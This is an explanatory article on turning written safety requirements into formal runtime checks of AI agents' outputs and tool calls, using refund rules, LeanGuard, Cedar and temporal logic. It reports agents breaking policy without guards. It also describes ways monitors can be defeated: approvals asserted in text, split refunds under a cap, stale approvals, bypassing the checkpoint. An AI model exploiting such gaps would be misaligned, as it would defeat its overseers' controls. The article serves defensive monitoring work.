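# How far natural-language safety requirements can be formalised for runtime checking of AI outputs

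## What it takes to check an AI output against a written requirement

Formalising a safety requirement means rewriting it in a language with exact meanings, so that a program can decide whether the requirement holds in a given case. Organisations that deploy language models write many such requirements. A hospital may forbid its assistant to recommend a drug that the patient must not take, and a shop may forbid its support agent to pay out money without authority. Staff cannot read every reply before it takes effect, so these organisations want software to check them. Most of the methods come from runtime verification, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as the discipline of checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property.

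A requirement states in ordinary language what an AI system's output must or must not do, and a policy is a set of requirements that apply together. A formal specification is a requirement rewritten in a formal language. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, divides runtime verification into three steps: specifying the wanted or unwanted behaviour, generating a monitor from that specification, and connecting the monitor to the running system. The monitor is a program that reads the trace (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results) and reports whether the trace satisfies or breaks the specification.

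The running example in that introduction is a traffic light, which emits events that a program can read directly. A language model mostly emits prose, which software must turn into facts before a monitor can use it. These facts are typed statements about the output or its context, such as "the reply recommends metformin". Checking an output therefore takes three steps. People (often with a language model's help) turn the written requirement into a formula, software turns the output and its context into facts, and the monitor combines the formula and facts into a verdict.

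### The refund rule

Take the requirement "a refund above $50 needs a manager's approval", in a shop whose support agent can call a payment tool. As a formula it is an implication:

for every refund r: amount(r) > 50 → approved(r)

The arrow means "if … then". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A $30 refund makes the left side false, so it satisfies the formula whatever the manager did. Rules about the order of events require temporal logic, and checking whether many rules can all hold at once requires an SMT solver, but the refund rule needs neither. Three proposed refunds illustrate how the refund rule works.

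| Proposed refund | amount > 50 | approved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, with a manager's approval on file | true | true | satisfied |
| $80, with a manager's refusal on file | true | false | broken |
| $80, with nothing on file about approval | true | unknown | undetermined |

Counting a missing record as "false", as a programmer might do for the last row, is not always safe. Here it would stop the refund. But if the policy also required that nobody had revoked the approval, counting a missing record of revocation as "false" would make "not revoked" true, and the requirement could pass without evidence. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids this problem. LeanGuard checks each tool call that an agent proposes before the call runs. It distinguishes "false" from "could not evaluate", and allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy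 evaluates without error. The design is fail-closed, meaning that it treats an undetermined fact as having its more dangerous value, so that doubt leads to blocking.

Leucker and Schallhart also argue for a third verdict, "inconclusive", but their reason is that a monitor reads an unfinished trace and later events may still decide the question. With the $80 refund, the decision is due and the evidence is missing. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor restricted to that view can be right about both. A monitor that refuses in both cases will sometimes refuse a refund that the manager had approved by telephone. The shop can also send doubtful cases to a person. In a case study in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a refund agent handled 200 simulated requests and proposed 847 actions.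 The control software allowed 423 of them, denied 312, and passed 112 to a human because the amount exceeded the approval threshold.

Logic can guarantee only the final step of a check, which derives a verdict from a formula and a set of facts. LeanGuard's policies, for example, allow a call when at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and nothing failed to evaluate. Sankar and colleagues, who developed LeanGuard, proved in the proof-checking language Lean that whenever the program allows a call, the facts and history it received satisfy the policy's formal meaning. They then ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they executed none. Sankar and colleagues note that the guarantee is relative to the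 specification they reviewed and the inputs they trusted. The proof does not cover how an English sentence was translated into a formula, or whether input facts such as a manager's approval are true.

### Three places where error enters

The formula may not express what its writers meant, which is a specification error. The $50 sentence does not specify whether the approval must come before the money moves, or whether one approval covers a second refund to the same customer. If a translator writes a formula that checks only whether a manager has approved some refund for this customer, an old approval of $60 would let a new refund of $900 through. If the translator writes "at least 50" for "above 50", the monitor would stop a refund of exactly $50, which the shop allows. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes the same two kinds of failure, in which a specification that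 is too weak lets unsafe systems pass and one that is too strong rejects correct ones.

Their example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which they give four candidate formulas. The loosest accepts any valid credential. One of the strictest requires certificates from both sides of the connection and a signed token that covers payments. No two of the four are equivalent, and choosing between them requires context beyond the sentence, for instance that the service handles credit cards and falls under an industry standard requiring proof of payment-specific authorisation. Nothing at runtime reveals a wrong choice. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that verification can succeed while checking the wrong specification entirely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38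 studies of agents that plan and act, and concluded that specification is the overall bottleneck.

A correct formula can still give the wrong result if the facts supplied to it are wrong. In the refund rule, the amount is a number in the tool call, so a program can read it directly. The approval is an event in the world, and the monitor needs a reliable record of it. If the monitor relies on the conversation, an agent or a customer can make the formula true by writing "the manager has approved this". Ferrando says that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events, never from text inside a tool's output.

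A genuine approval can also mislead if it is out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a $4,800 insurance payout approved under a rule with a $5,000 limit. A later estimate puts the claim at $7,200, so the approval no longer covers the payment. The refund rule can avoid this problem by defining "approved" as approval for a specific refund, at a specific amount, that can be used only once. LeanGuard does this for customers' confirmations by tying each one to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at the time.

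When a requirement concerns what a reply says, there may be no database to consult, and another language model often has to extract the facts. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety layer for mental-health chatbots in which a language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts. Its verification shows that the layer applies the clinicians' rules consistently to those facts, but does not show that the facts match the conversation. Checking also requires a record of the relevant event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed agents' logged behaviour against formal policies and concluded that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the log contains as on what the formal language can express.

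The remaining source of error is the rule itself. Suppose the formula says exactly what the shop meant and every fact is right. A customer asks for $98 back, and the agent pays $49 twice. Neither refund exceeds $50, so both verdicts are correct, but the shop has paid out $98 without a manager seeing it. The shop also needed a limit on the running total. The refund example in *Matoi* (2026) uses a shared ledger to cap cumulative refunds, separately from the ceiling on each one. In a test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator demanded a $1,200 refund that the agent should have escalated without paying anything. A hard $500 ceiling stopped any refund above that amount but could not stop a partial refund below it. Stopping that would have taken another rule, such as one requiring a manager's recorded authorisation.

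A policy can also fail because it covers the wrong channel. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the text of replies. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. Fixing the formulas about tool calls would not prevent these attacks. Someone has to decide that the policy should cover replies and then find a way to check them.

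### Mistaken verdicts and the LLM judge

A check can pass an output that breaks the requirement (a false approval) or stop or flag one that meets it (a false alarm). A wrong formula or a wrong fact can cause either error. The split refund causes neither, since both payments meet the requirement as written. An organisation that counts only these two errors will never discover that its rule is inadequate, however many outputs it samples.

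The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing in this field because authors disagree about which verdict is the positive one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses "false positive" for a false approval, whereas a security engineer would normally mean a false alarm. The paper describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether a model's output follows an instruction by combining logical checks with calls to the language model GPT-4.1. NSVIF made 23 false approvals, which arose because GPT-4.1 altered the output while passing it to the checker, so the checker judged the altered text. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from GPT-4.1 misjudging questions of meaning and only one from a constraint that the system had wrongly read into the instruction. In that experiment, far more errors came from mistakes about the output than from mistakes in formalising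 the instruction, though instructions about the form of a text may well be easier to formalise than safety rules.

Failing closed prevents the false approvals that missing evidence would cause, but it raises a false alarm whenever the manager approved and nobody recorded it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. A false alarm that makes a customer wait a day for $80 does little harm.

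Many developers skip formulas and ask a language model, called an LLM judge, whether an output meets a requirement. The judges in *trajectory-judge* (2026) receive eight duties of a refund agent in plain English, such as refunding exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised. They write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. This method is quick to set up and can be applied to requirements that nobody knows how to formalise, but no step of the check carries a guarantee. *Position* (2026) observes that soundness becomes probabilistic when the verifier is itself a learned judge.

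Sankar and colleagues used a judge alongside their formal policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of those in which LeanGuard was active and gave the agent the reason for refusing a call. Every executed call in the guarded episodes had satisfied the formal policy. When the team audited the 88 flagged guarded episodes, they found some clear mistakes by the judge, including 18 in which it flagged switching on roaming for a customer whose records showed that the line was abroad. They also found requirements missing from the formal policy and confirmations that the simulated approval screen had wrongly generated. Although the judge was unreliable, it helped the team find gaps in the specification and errors in the facts that the proof could not reveal.

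A formal check may still rely on a language model to supply the facts, but the model then has a narrower question to answer. "Did the customer mention an allergy?" is easier to answer, and easier for a person to audit afterwards, than "Is this reply acceptable?"

### Why check at runtime

Testing, proof and runtime checking establish different things about the refund agent. Testing before release means running the agent through perhaps a thousand invented conversations and counting the unapproved refunds. This shows how the agent behaves in those conversations but only suggests how it would behave in others. A proof about the model would establish that no conversation can lead it to propose an unapproved refund. A runtime check determines only whether the refund currently proposed may go ahead. Bartocci and colleagues describe runtime checking as trading coverage for precise information about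 a single execution, so a correct verdict on today's refund doesn't guarantee anything about tomorrow's. But the monitor will check tomorrow's refund too. Leucker and Schallhart note that runtime verification built into a finished system amounts to "testing forever".

The proof is currently out of reach for language models. One obstacle, described in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) allows about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may in the worst case have to try them all. Methods that analyse the inside of the network avoid this enumeration but scale poorly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports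 that the largest network in the 2026 contest for such tools had 138 million parameters. The benchmark built around vision transformers, which are relatives of language models, used deliberately shallow and narrow networks of about 70,000 parameters. The tools had to prove only that changing each pixel of a given image very slightly leaves its label the same. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but verified only how it closes quotation marks, and did so on a specially constructed component that replaced the original mechanism.

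Some guarantees are still possible for large models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a particular prompt passes a chosen check. The method explores the most likely replies first and counts the unexplored remainder as uncertain. It works on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and takes about two minutes per prompt for replies of up to 32 tokens, provided the user can see the model's next-token probabilities. The guarantee covers only the prompts examined. It also depends on the chosen check, as a monitor does, so an error in the specification would undermine it in the same way.

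A monitor does not need access to a model's internals. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) gives the main reasons why language models suit runtime checking: their internal reasoning is opaque, their developers keep updating them, and outsiders can observe little beyond their outputs. The refund monitor needs only an amount and an approval record, so its formula stays the same whichever model proposes the refund, even if the supplier replaces that model.

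However, the monitor can block a refund only if the refund has to pass through it. Ferrando lists four conditions for blocking to prevent unsafe effects: every effect must go through a checkpoint that can hold it back, the check must use the actual history up to that moment, the monitor must reject every unsafe candidate action, and a rejection or a failure must stop the action. Two refunds processed at the same instant can violate the second condition if each is checked against a record that does not yet show the other. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can avoid the checkpoint by running the model without the monitor, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues want guarantees about the model itself before its release.

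## Deciding which requirements a machine can check

Before anyone writes a formula, someone has to read the policy and decide which requirements software can check. The refund rule was easy because a tool call and a record supply its two facts. For "Be polite to customers", a program has no comparable data to read. Requirements fall into six classes, based on what a check would have to observe.

### Six classes of requirement

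| Class | Example | What a check has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | The abstract of a report has at least 100 words | The characters of the text |
| A typed action and its arguments | A flight reservation has at most five passengers | The arguments of one tool call |
| History of actions | The agent runs the full test suite before it commits code | An ordered log of earlier events |
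| A rule over facts stated in text | The agent books a flight only after the customer has seen a full summary and agreed | What the agent showed and what the customer answered |
| Meaning, tone or intent | A medical assistant stays neutral | The sense of the reply |
| Truth or effects in the world | Whatever the agent tells a passenger about a flight is true | The state of the world |

Ordinary code can decide requirements about form, a tool call's arguments and, if the log is complete, the history of actions. A rule over facts stated in text can also be written exactly in logic, but something must first extract those facts from the text. Requirements about meaning, tone or intent depend entirely on interpreting the text. The trace can't establish whether a statement is true or what effects an action has. For example, an agent can accurately repeat a departure time from a database that is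 wrong. A requirement to treat similar customers alike falls outside these six types because it compares several runs, so checking a single output can't decide it.

The wording of a requirement doesn't always show how it has to be checked. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,415 constraints from the instructions of 50 real agent applications and assigned each one a checking method: Python code, a language model, or both. Their scheme uses both to check a requirement for a 100-word abstract, even though code alone might seem enough. A language model first finds the abstract within the output, and code then counts its words.

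One sentence can also contain conditions of different classes. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline from two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that ignored the need for judgement would approve any disclosure that mentioned a conflict. It is therefore better to split requirements into single conditions before sorting them.

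### How many written requirements software can enforce

The most detailed count comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which first looked for written requirements in benchmarks, the standard test suites researchers use to compare systems. A search of preprints from January 2022 to March 2026 found 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents that call tools, and 85% of them stated no verifiable requirement. Forty-nine (61%) gave the agent no safety requirement, and 19 (24%) gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. Seven had requirements precise enough to verify, and five gave too little information to classify.

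Missing requirements can't always be reconstructed from test data. Hong and colleagues planned to reconstruct rules for 20 benchmarks from the answers the benchmarks' designers had marked as correct, but found that the answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales agents, the agent must refuse to say whether a lead counts as qualified "considering recent discussions", because answering would breach privacy. But it must answer an almost identical question that begins "after assessing recent discussions", so no single requirement fits both cases.

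For the next study, the team needed policies with verifiable rules. They chose τ²-Bench, which tests an airline's customer-service agent, and *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), which tests a car's voice assistant. To cover a high-stakes field, they added MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they used software to write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, with no mention of enforcement. An automated hazard analysis, which derives requirements from the harms a system might cause, then produced 5,138 candidates. The team sampled, merged and split these until 38 remained, which brought the policy to 88 rules.

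The researchers then asked of each requirement whether any of six kinds of check could enforce it:

- **API validation** compares a tool call with known data before it runs, for example whether the ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.
- **Schema constraints** reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user.
- **Temporal logic** controls order, for example by blocking every other tool until the customer has logged in.
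- **Information-flow control** keeps certain data, such as other passengers' details, from reaching the agent.
- **User confirmation** obtains the customer's consent through a fixed step in the software instead of a question that the model words itself.
- **Response templates** replace the model's wording with a prepared message.

| Policy | Statements | Actual requirements on the agent | Enforceable | Share of enforceable that API validation covers |
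|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | |

The excluded statements gave information, concerned the wider system, or assumed tools the medical assistant did not have. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which took more work to build.

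Hong and colleagues sorted the 33 unenforceable requirements into four groups. The first concerns style, such as the requirement that the medical assistant remain neutral and offer no medical judgement. The second forbids invention, such as the rule that the airline agent may pass on only what the customer or the tools have supplied. The third prescribes a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. Both steps are questions in a conversation, so a log of tool calls would not show their order. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

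Rewording can make some of these requirements enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that easily, but the rule would turn away a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel", and it would not stop the agent from promising money in conversation. The check is reliable but enforces a different requirement, so the organisation has to decide whether the new requirement is close enough to the original.

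### What the checks changed

Hong and colleagues also ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. All the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench (airline) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
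| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks switched on, violations fell to zero everywhere. This follows from the design, because the same programs counted violations in the unguarded runs and blocked them in the guarded ones. Any specification error in a check would also affect the count. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which is more independent evidence although it relies partly on an LLM judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

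Task success rose with guards in every comparison, although the gains on the airline tasks were too small to rule out chance. This result is more surprising, since people often expect guards to get in an agent's way. The error messages may explain the gains, because they identified the requirement each blocked call had broken. In the traces, the agent often used this information to find a permitted way to finish the task.

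For the medical policy, the team wrote checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already implemented one, and the other ten required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. "Enforceable" here means that a program could check the rule once an expert had supplied the content. In a hospital, the rules that need an expert may well be the most important. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) later used a language model to translate more of the 88 rules, though their checks could not block anything that happened only in dialogue.

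### How far the 74% generalises

How many requirements a machine can check depends largely on how far an organisation is willing to rebuild its agent. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) independently divided the same airline policy into 43 requirements and found that a program could settle only 14 (33%) from a tool call's arguments. The other 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. According to the paper's catalogue, ten of these need only the lookup, for example to see whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. A check with access to the airline's database could therefore decide 24 of the 43 (56%).

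That leaves 19 requirements that involve the conversation. Hong and colleagues reach 82% for this policy partly because they count changes to the agent as checks. With a fixed confirmation step, for instance, the software records the customer's "yes" as an event, so no one has to interpret a sentence. The two teams divided the policy differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But an airline that wants to check its existing agent without redesigning it should expect a share closer to half than to four fifths.

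Kang and colleagues also showed how much a verifier can depend on the conversation. Their verifier, a language model, read the policy and the conversation before each change to a booking. The agent completed 26% of the runs that required such a change when the verifier could read the conversation, and none of 104 when it could not.

Hong and colleagues' agents all have narrow jobs, which makes it easier to list the rules in advance. The number of tools seems to matter less. The car assistant has 58 tools, compared with 16 for the airline agent and eight for the medical assistant, yet its policy had the highest enforceable share. Even so, CAR-bench, the car assistant's benchmark, scores compliance with its 19 policies partly by automated rules and partly by a language model. Hong and colleagues found no verifiable rules that applied across tasks in any of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose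 agents.

Coding agents provide a test outside these narrow settings. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. The rest involved something a computer system can observe: the contents of files (38%), a single event such as a command (29%), or several events together (16%). This observable share is higher than the earlier 74%, but only 26% of the observable rules named the exact commands, files or patterns to look for. Most of the others relied on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and some depended on what the user had approved for the current task. Only about 22% of all the rules were both observable and complete as written. Many of the rules are engineering conventions, which may be easier to observe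 than safety rules.

Regulations fall in a similar range when they are split into single conditions. Rhodes examined 231 such conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and counted 153 (66%) as checkable by a fixed procedure. For the rules of a deployed credit agent, the figure was 49 of 73 (67%). But only 20 of 53 whole FINRA rules (38%) qualified, because a program cannot check a whole rule if even one of its conditions needs judgement. These figures are approximate, since a language model labelled the 231 conditions and a single person labelled the 53 rules.

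### A procedure for triage

Sorting a long policy is tedious, so an organisation may want to leave it to a language model. Rhodes tested four models and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulations. On the credit agent's rules, the models erred in the same direction, classifying as checkable between 29% and 71% of the conditions that need judgement. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often about the regulations but did not make them reliable. On the 71 conditions where the instructions produced new agreement, the models were right 58% of the time, whereas always answering "checkable" would have been right 75% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and current ones may do better. Still, an organisation's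 own policy needs sorting only when it changes, so it is practical for people to do it.

Whoever sorts the requirements should be more wary of giving a fixed program a requirement that needs judgement than of sending a simple date comparison to a language model. The cost of the unnecessary model call appears on the bill, but the fixed program approves outputs that nobody has assessed, and its verdicts look the same as any others.

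Each condition should specify the exact value that the check will read. For the refund rule, these values are the amount and the approval for that particular refund. If nobody can name a value for "the disclosure is adequate", that condition is not ready for a formal check.

**Who records the value.** As with the manager's approval, the agent must not be able to write the value that the check reads. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field, so a check that read it would confirm only the agent's own account. The same problem can affect Hong and colleagues' check on cancelled tickets, which compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. That check establishes ownership only if something other than the agent ties the ID to the customer's login. The remedy is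 often to change who makes the record, for instance by giving the customer a consent button that the agent cannot press.

**One test is whether two informed people would agree on the value.** Giving both people the same sample of outputs and comparing their answers is better than guessing. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, three annotators judged whether answers violated a norm. All three agreed on 75% of the items. If the people applying a rule disagree that often, a single verdict from a program doesn't show that the answer is disputed.

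A formal check suits a condition that people agree on and whose value a trusted system records. If people agree on the condition but its value has to be read from text, a model judge is reasonable once someone has compared its answers with those of human readers. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which a model judge and trained annotators gave the same answer on 95% of 3,864 items about clinical conversations. Human review suits conditions on which informed people disagree, and those where even a few wrong approvals would do serious harm.

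When model judges disagree about what a rule means, someone with authority over the policy has to choose an interpretation before their verdicts can count as right or wrong. Adding more judges does not settle the dispute. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. One flagged 48% of the responses and the others about 36%, mostly because they interpreted the principles differently.

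| Condition | Observable | Who records it | Would informed people agree? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund above $50 has a manager's approval | The amount and the approval for this refund | Payment and approval systems | Yes | Formal check |
| The customer has consented | The customer's answer | A consent button, if the firm adds one | Yes, with the button | Formal check; without the button, a model judge |
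| The firm disclosed the conflict within three business days | Two timestamps | The firm's own systems | Yes | Formal check |
| The conflict was material | The circumstances of the case | Nobody records it as a single value | Often not | Human review |
| The medical assistant stayed neutral | The wording of the reply | The trace | Test on a sample | Model judge if they agree, human review if not |

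Sorting conditions this way also prevents confusion about guarantees. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) separates how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a mechanism enforces it. An organisation can connect a model judge to a switch that reliably blocks every reply the judge rejects, but a reply that the judge wrongly accepts will still reach the patient.

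## Choosing a formal language and a monitor

Once someone has named the exact value that each condition reads, they must choose a language to write the condition in. A more expressive language can state more rules, but it usually has drawbacks: the monitor needs more time or memory, people find the formulas harder to review, and automatic analysis may fail to give an answer. A sensible default is the simplest language that can state the whole requirement.

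| Language | What it can state | A rule that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and schemas | The form of one output | A reply never contains a full card number | No access to meaning or to earlier events |
| Authorisation languages | Who may do what, to which resource, under what conditions | A refund above $50 needs approval | No memory of earlier actions |
| Past-time temporal logic | The order of events | The agent discloses account data only after authentication | Yes-or-no facts only |
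| Metric first-order temporal logic | Order, data and time limits | The same customer authenticated within the last 15 minutes | Memory grows with the data |
| Signal temporal logic | Numbers that change over time | A pump stops within five minutes of a low glucose reading | Needs a stream of measurements |
| Rules for an SMT solver | Arithmetic, text and order together, including steps still to come | A refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card | Slower checks, sometimes without an answer |

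### Patterns, schemas and constrained decoding

A pattern such as "sixteen digits, with optional spaces or hyphens between them" finds most card numbers in a reply. It matches characters without regard to meaning, so it misses a card number spelled out in words and flags a sixteen-digit parcel number. For structured output, the equivalent is a schema, which lists each field with its type and range. To enforce the airline's passenger limit, the schema would require the field "passengers" to be a whole number from one to five.

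Software can check a finished output against a schema, or it can use constrained decoding to prevent the model from producing output that violates it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoder sets the probability to zero for each token that could not continue a valid output, and picks from the rest. If the schema allows one to five passengers, for example, only the digits 1 to 5 could follow the field name "passengers". Constrained decoding guarantees only that the output fits the schema, so a model that misinterprets the customer's request can still produce a well-formed booking for the wrong flight.

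Constrained decoding also requires control over how the model generates text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that has two versions for this reason. With an open-weight model, Agent-C generates a tool call piece by piece and can discard a single argument of the wrong type. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities of all tokens, so with their models Agent-C has to reject the whole call and resend the entire prompt.

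### Authorisation languages

An authorisation language decides whether one request may go ahead. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is already in commercial use for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool requests and evaluates each one against Cedar policies. *AutoCedar* (2026) sets out the form of a rule. It has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that covers the principal (whoever is acting), the action and the resource, and optional conditions that begin with "when" or "unless". With the amount in cents, the refund rule could look like this:

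```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 5000 || context.approved };
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit.

Whether a rule permits or forbids an action matters when evidence is missing. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the evaluator ignores a policy that produces an error. Suppose a request for an $80 refund arrives without the "approved" field. The rule above produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and fails closed, blocking the refund because nothing else permits it. If the shop had instead permitted all refunds and added a rule forbidding those above $50 without approval, Cedar would ignore the forbid rule and fail open, letting the refund through. Cedar's validator can catch some such mistakes in advance, because it compares every attribute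 in a policy with a schema of what requests contain.

Cedar is deliberately limited, which makes its policies easy to analyse. A compiler translates them into formulas for an SMT solver, and *How We Built Cedar* describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable. The solver can therefore determine, for example, whether tidying up a set of policies has changed the permissions they grant. *Cedar* (2024) gives this use as a reason for the design.

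However, Cedar keeps no record of past actions. Mondl and colleagues call it "stateless by design" and note that this limits workflows that depend on the order of actions. A Cedar rule can require authentication only if other software tracks the session and supplies "authenticated" as an attribute. That software then contains the logic about order, which Cedar's analysis does not cover.

### Rules about order

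A regular expression over tool calls can express order by specifying the sequences an agent may follow. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such expressions in a system that writes a new policy for each task. If a user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then permit a payment only if the recipient and amount match a listed transaction. A plain list of permitted tools would contain the same two tools but allow any payment to anyone. On a benchmark of long tasks, assuming an attacker had full control of the agent, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% of attacks, while tool lists ruled out 32%.

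A regular expression excludes every sequence that it does not list, which suits a single task. A standing rule such as "disclose account data only after authentication" has to hold whatever else the agent does. Temporal logic suits it better because the formula mentions only the relevant events. Three operators cover most rules of this kind:

- **always p**: p holds at every step.
- **once p**: p holds now or held at some earlier step.
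- **p since q**: q holds now or held at some earlier step, and p has held at every step after that.

The authentication rule becomes "always (disclose → once authenticated)". "Once" and "since" look only backwards, so a monitor can decide each step as it arrives. It doesn't need to keep the trace, because the value of each operator depends only on the current event and on its own previous value:

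once(p) now = p now, or once(p) before

(p since q) now = q now, or [p now and (p since q) before]

At the first step, "before" counts as false.

The English sentence leaves open whether an authentication still counts after the customer logs out. If it does, "once authenticated" is the right condition. If it doesn't, the condition should be "(not logged out) since authenticated". Over five steps, the two readings give different results:

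| Step | Event | once authenticated | (not logged out) since authenticated | Rule with "once" | Rule with "since" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent tries to disclose the balance | false | false | broken | broken |
| 2 | Customer authenticates | true | true | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | Agent tries to disclose the balance | true | true | satisfied | satisfied |
| 4 | Customer logs out | true | false | satisfied | satisfied |
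| 5 | Agent tries to disclose recent payments | true | false | satisfied | broken |

At step 4 nobody authenticates and "not logged out" is false, so "since" becomes false. At step 5 "not logged out" is true again, but "since" stays false because it was false at step 4 and nobody has authenticated again. "Once" never returns to false, so the rule that uses it lets the agent disclose payments to whoever is at the keyboard after the customer has left.

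*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) turned update rules like these into a general algorithm for testing NASA's software. The algorithm splits a formula into its subformulas and stores two bits for each, one for the current step and one for the previous step. When an event arrives, it evaluates the subformulas from smallest to largest, ending with the whole formula. If the whole formula is false, it reports a violation. It then copies the current values over the old ones. The running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula. The rule with "since" has six subformulas, so its monitor needs 12 bits however long the conversation lasts, plus any memory it uses to read the events.

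When the monitor also blocks actions, "always" can make it block legitimate ones. The attempt at step 1 broke the rule, so the full formula, which begins with "always", is false from then on. A monitor that blocked whenever the full formula was false would also stop the legitimate disclosure at step 3. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando recommends a gate that checks only whether the current request is acceptable given the history, with a separate audit log to record the earlier breach. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is unsafe because it can erase an approval or a revocation that later decisions need.

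### Adding data, deadlines and measurements

The facts in the authentication rule are simply true or false. If one agent serves two customers and a single monitor reads both conversations, Ana's authentication would unlock Ben's account. Metric first-order temporal logic solves this by adding variables and time limits:

always, for every customer c: disclose(c) → once within the last 15 minutes authenticated(c)

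Ferrando tested what happens when such a variable is lost. An agent needed approval for an incident before publishing a report about it. With separate histories for each incident, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports in the test. When he removed the incident's identity from the temporal monitor's input, approval for one incident let through a report about another. A separate simple monitor for each customer or incident would also work here, but not for rules that relate several customers to one another.

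The extra expressiveness requires more memory, because the monitor now has to store who authenticated and when. A time limit lets it discard entries older than 15 minutes, whereas a plain "once" would require it to keep every customer's entry indefinitely. Versions of the logic that include sums could also express the limit on total refunds that would have caught the agent paying $49 twice.

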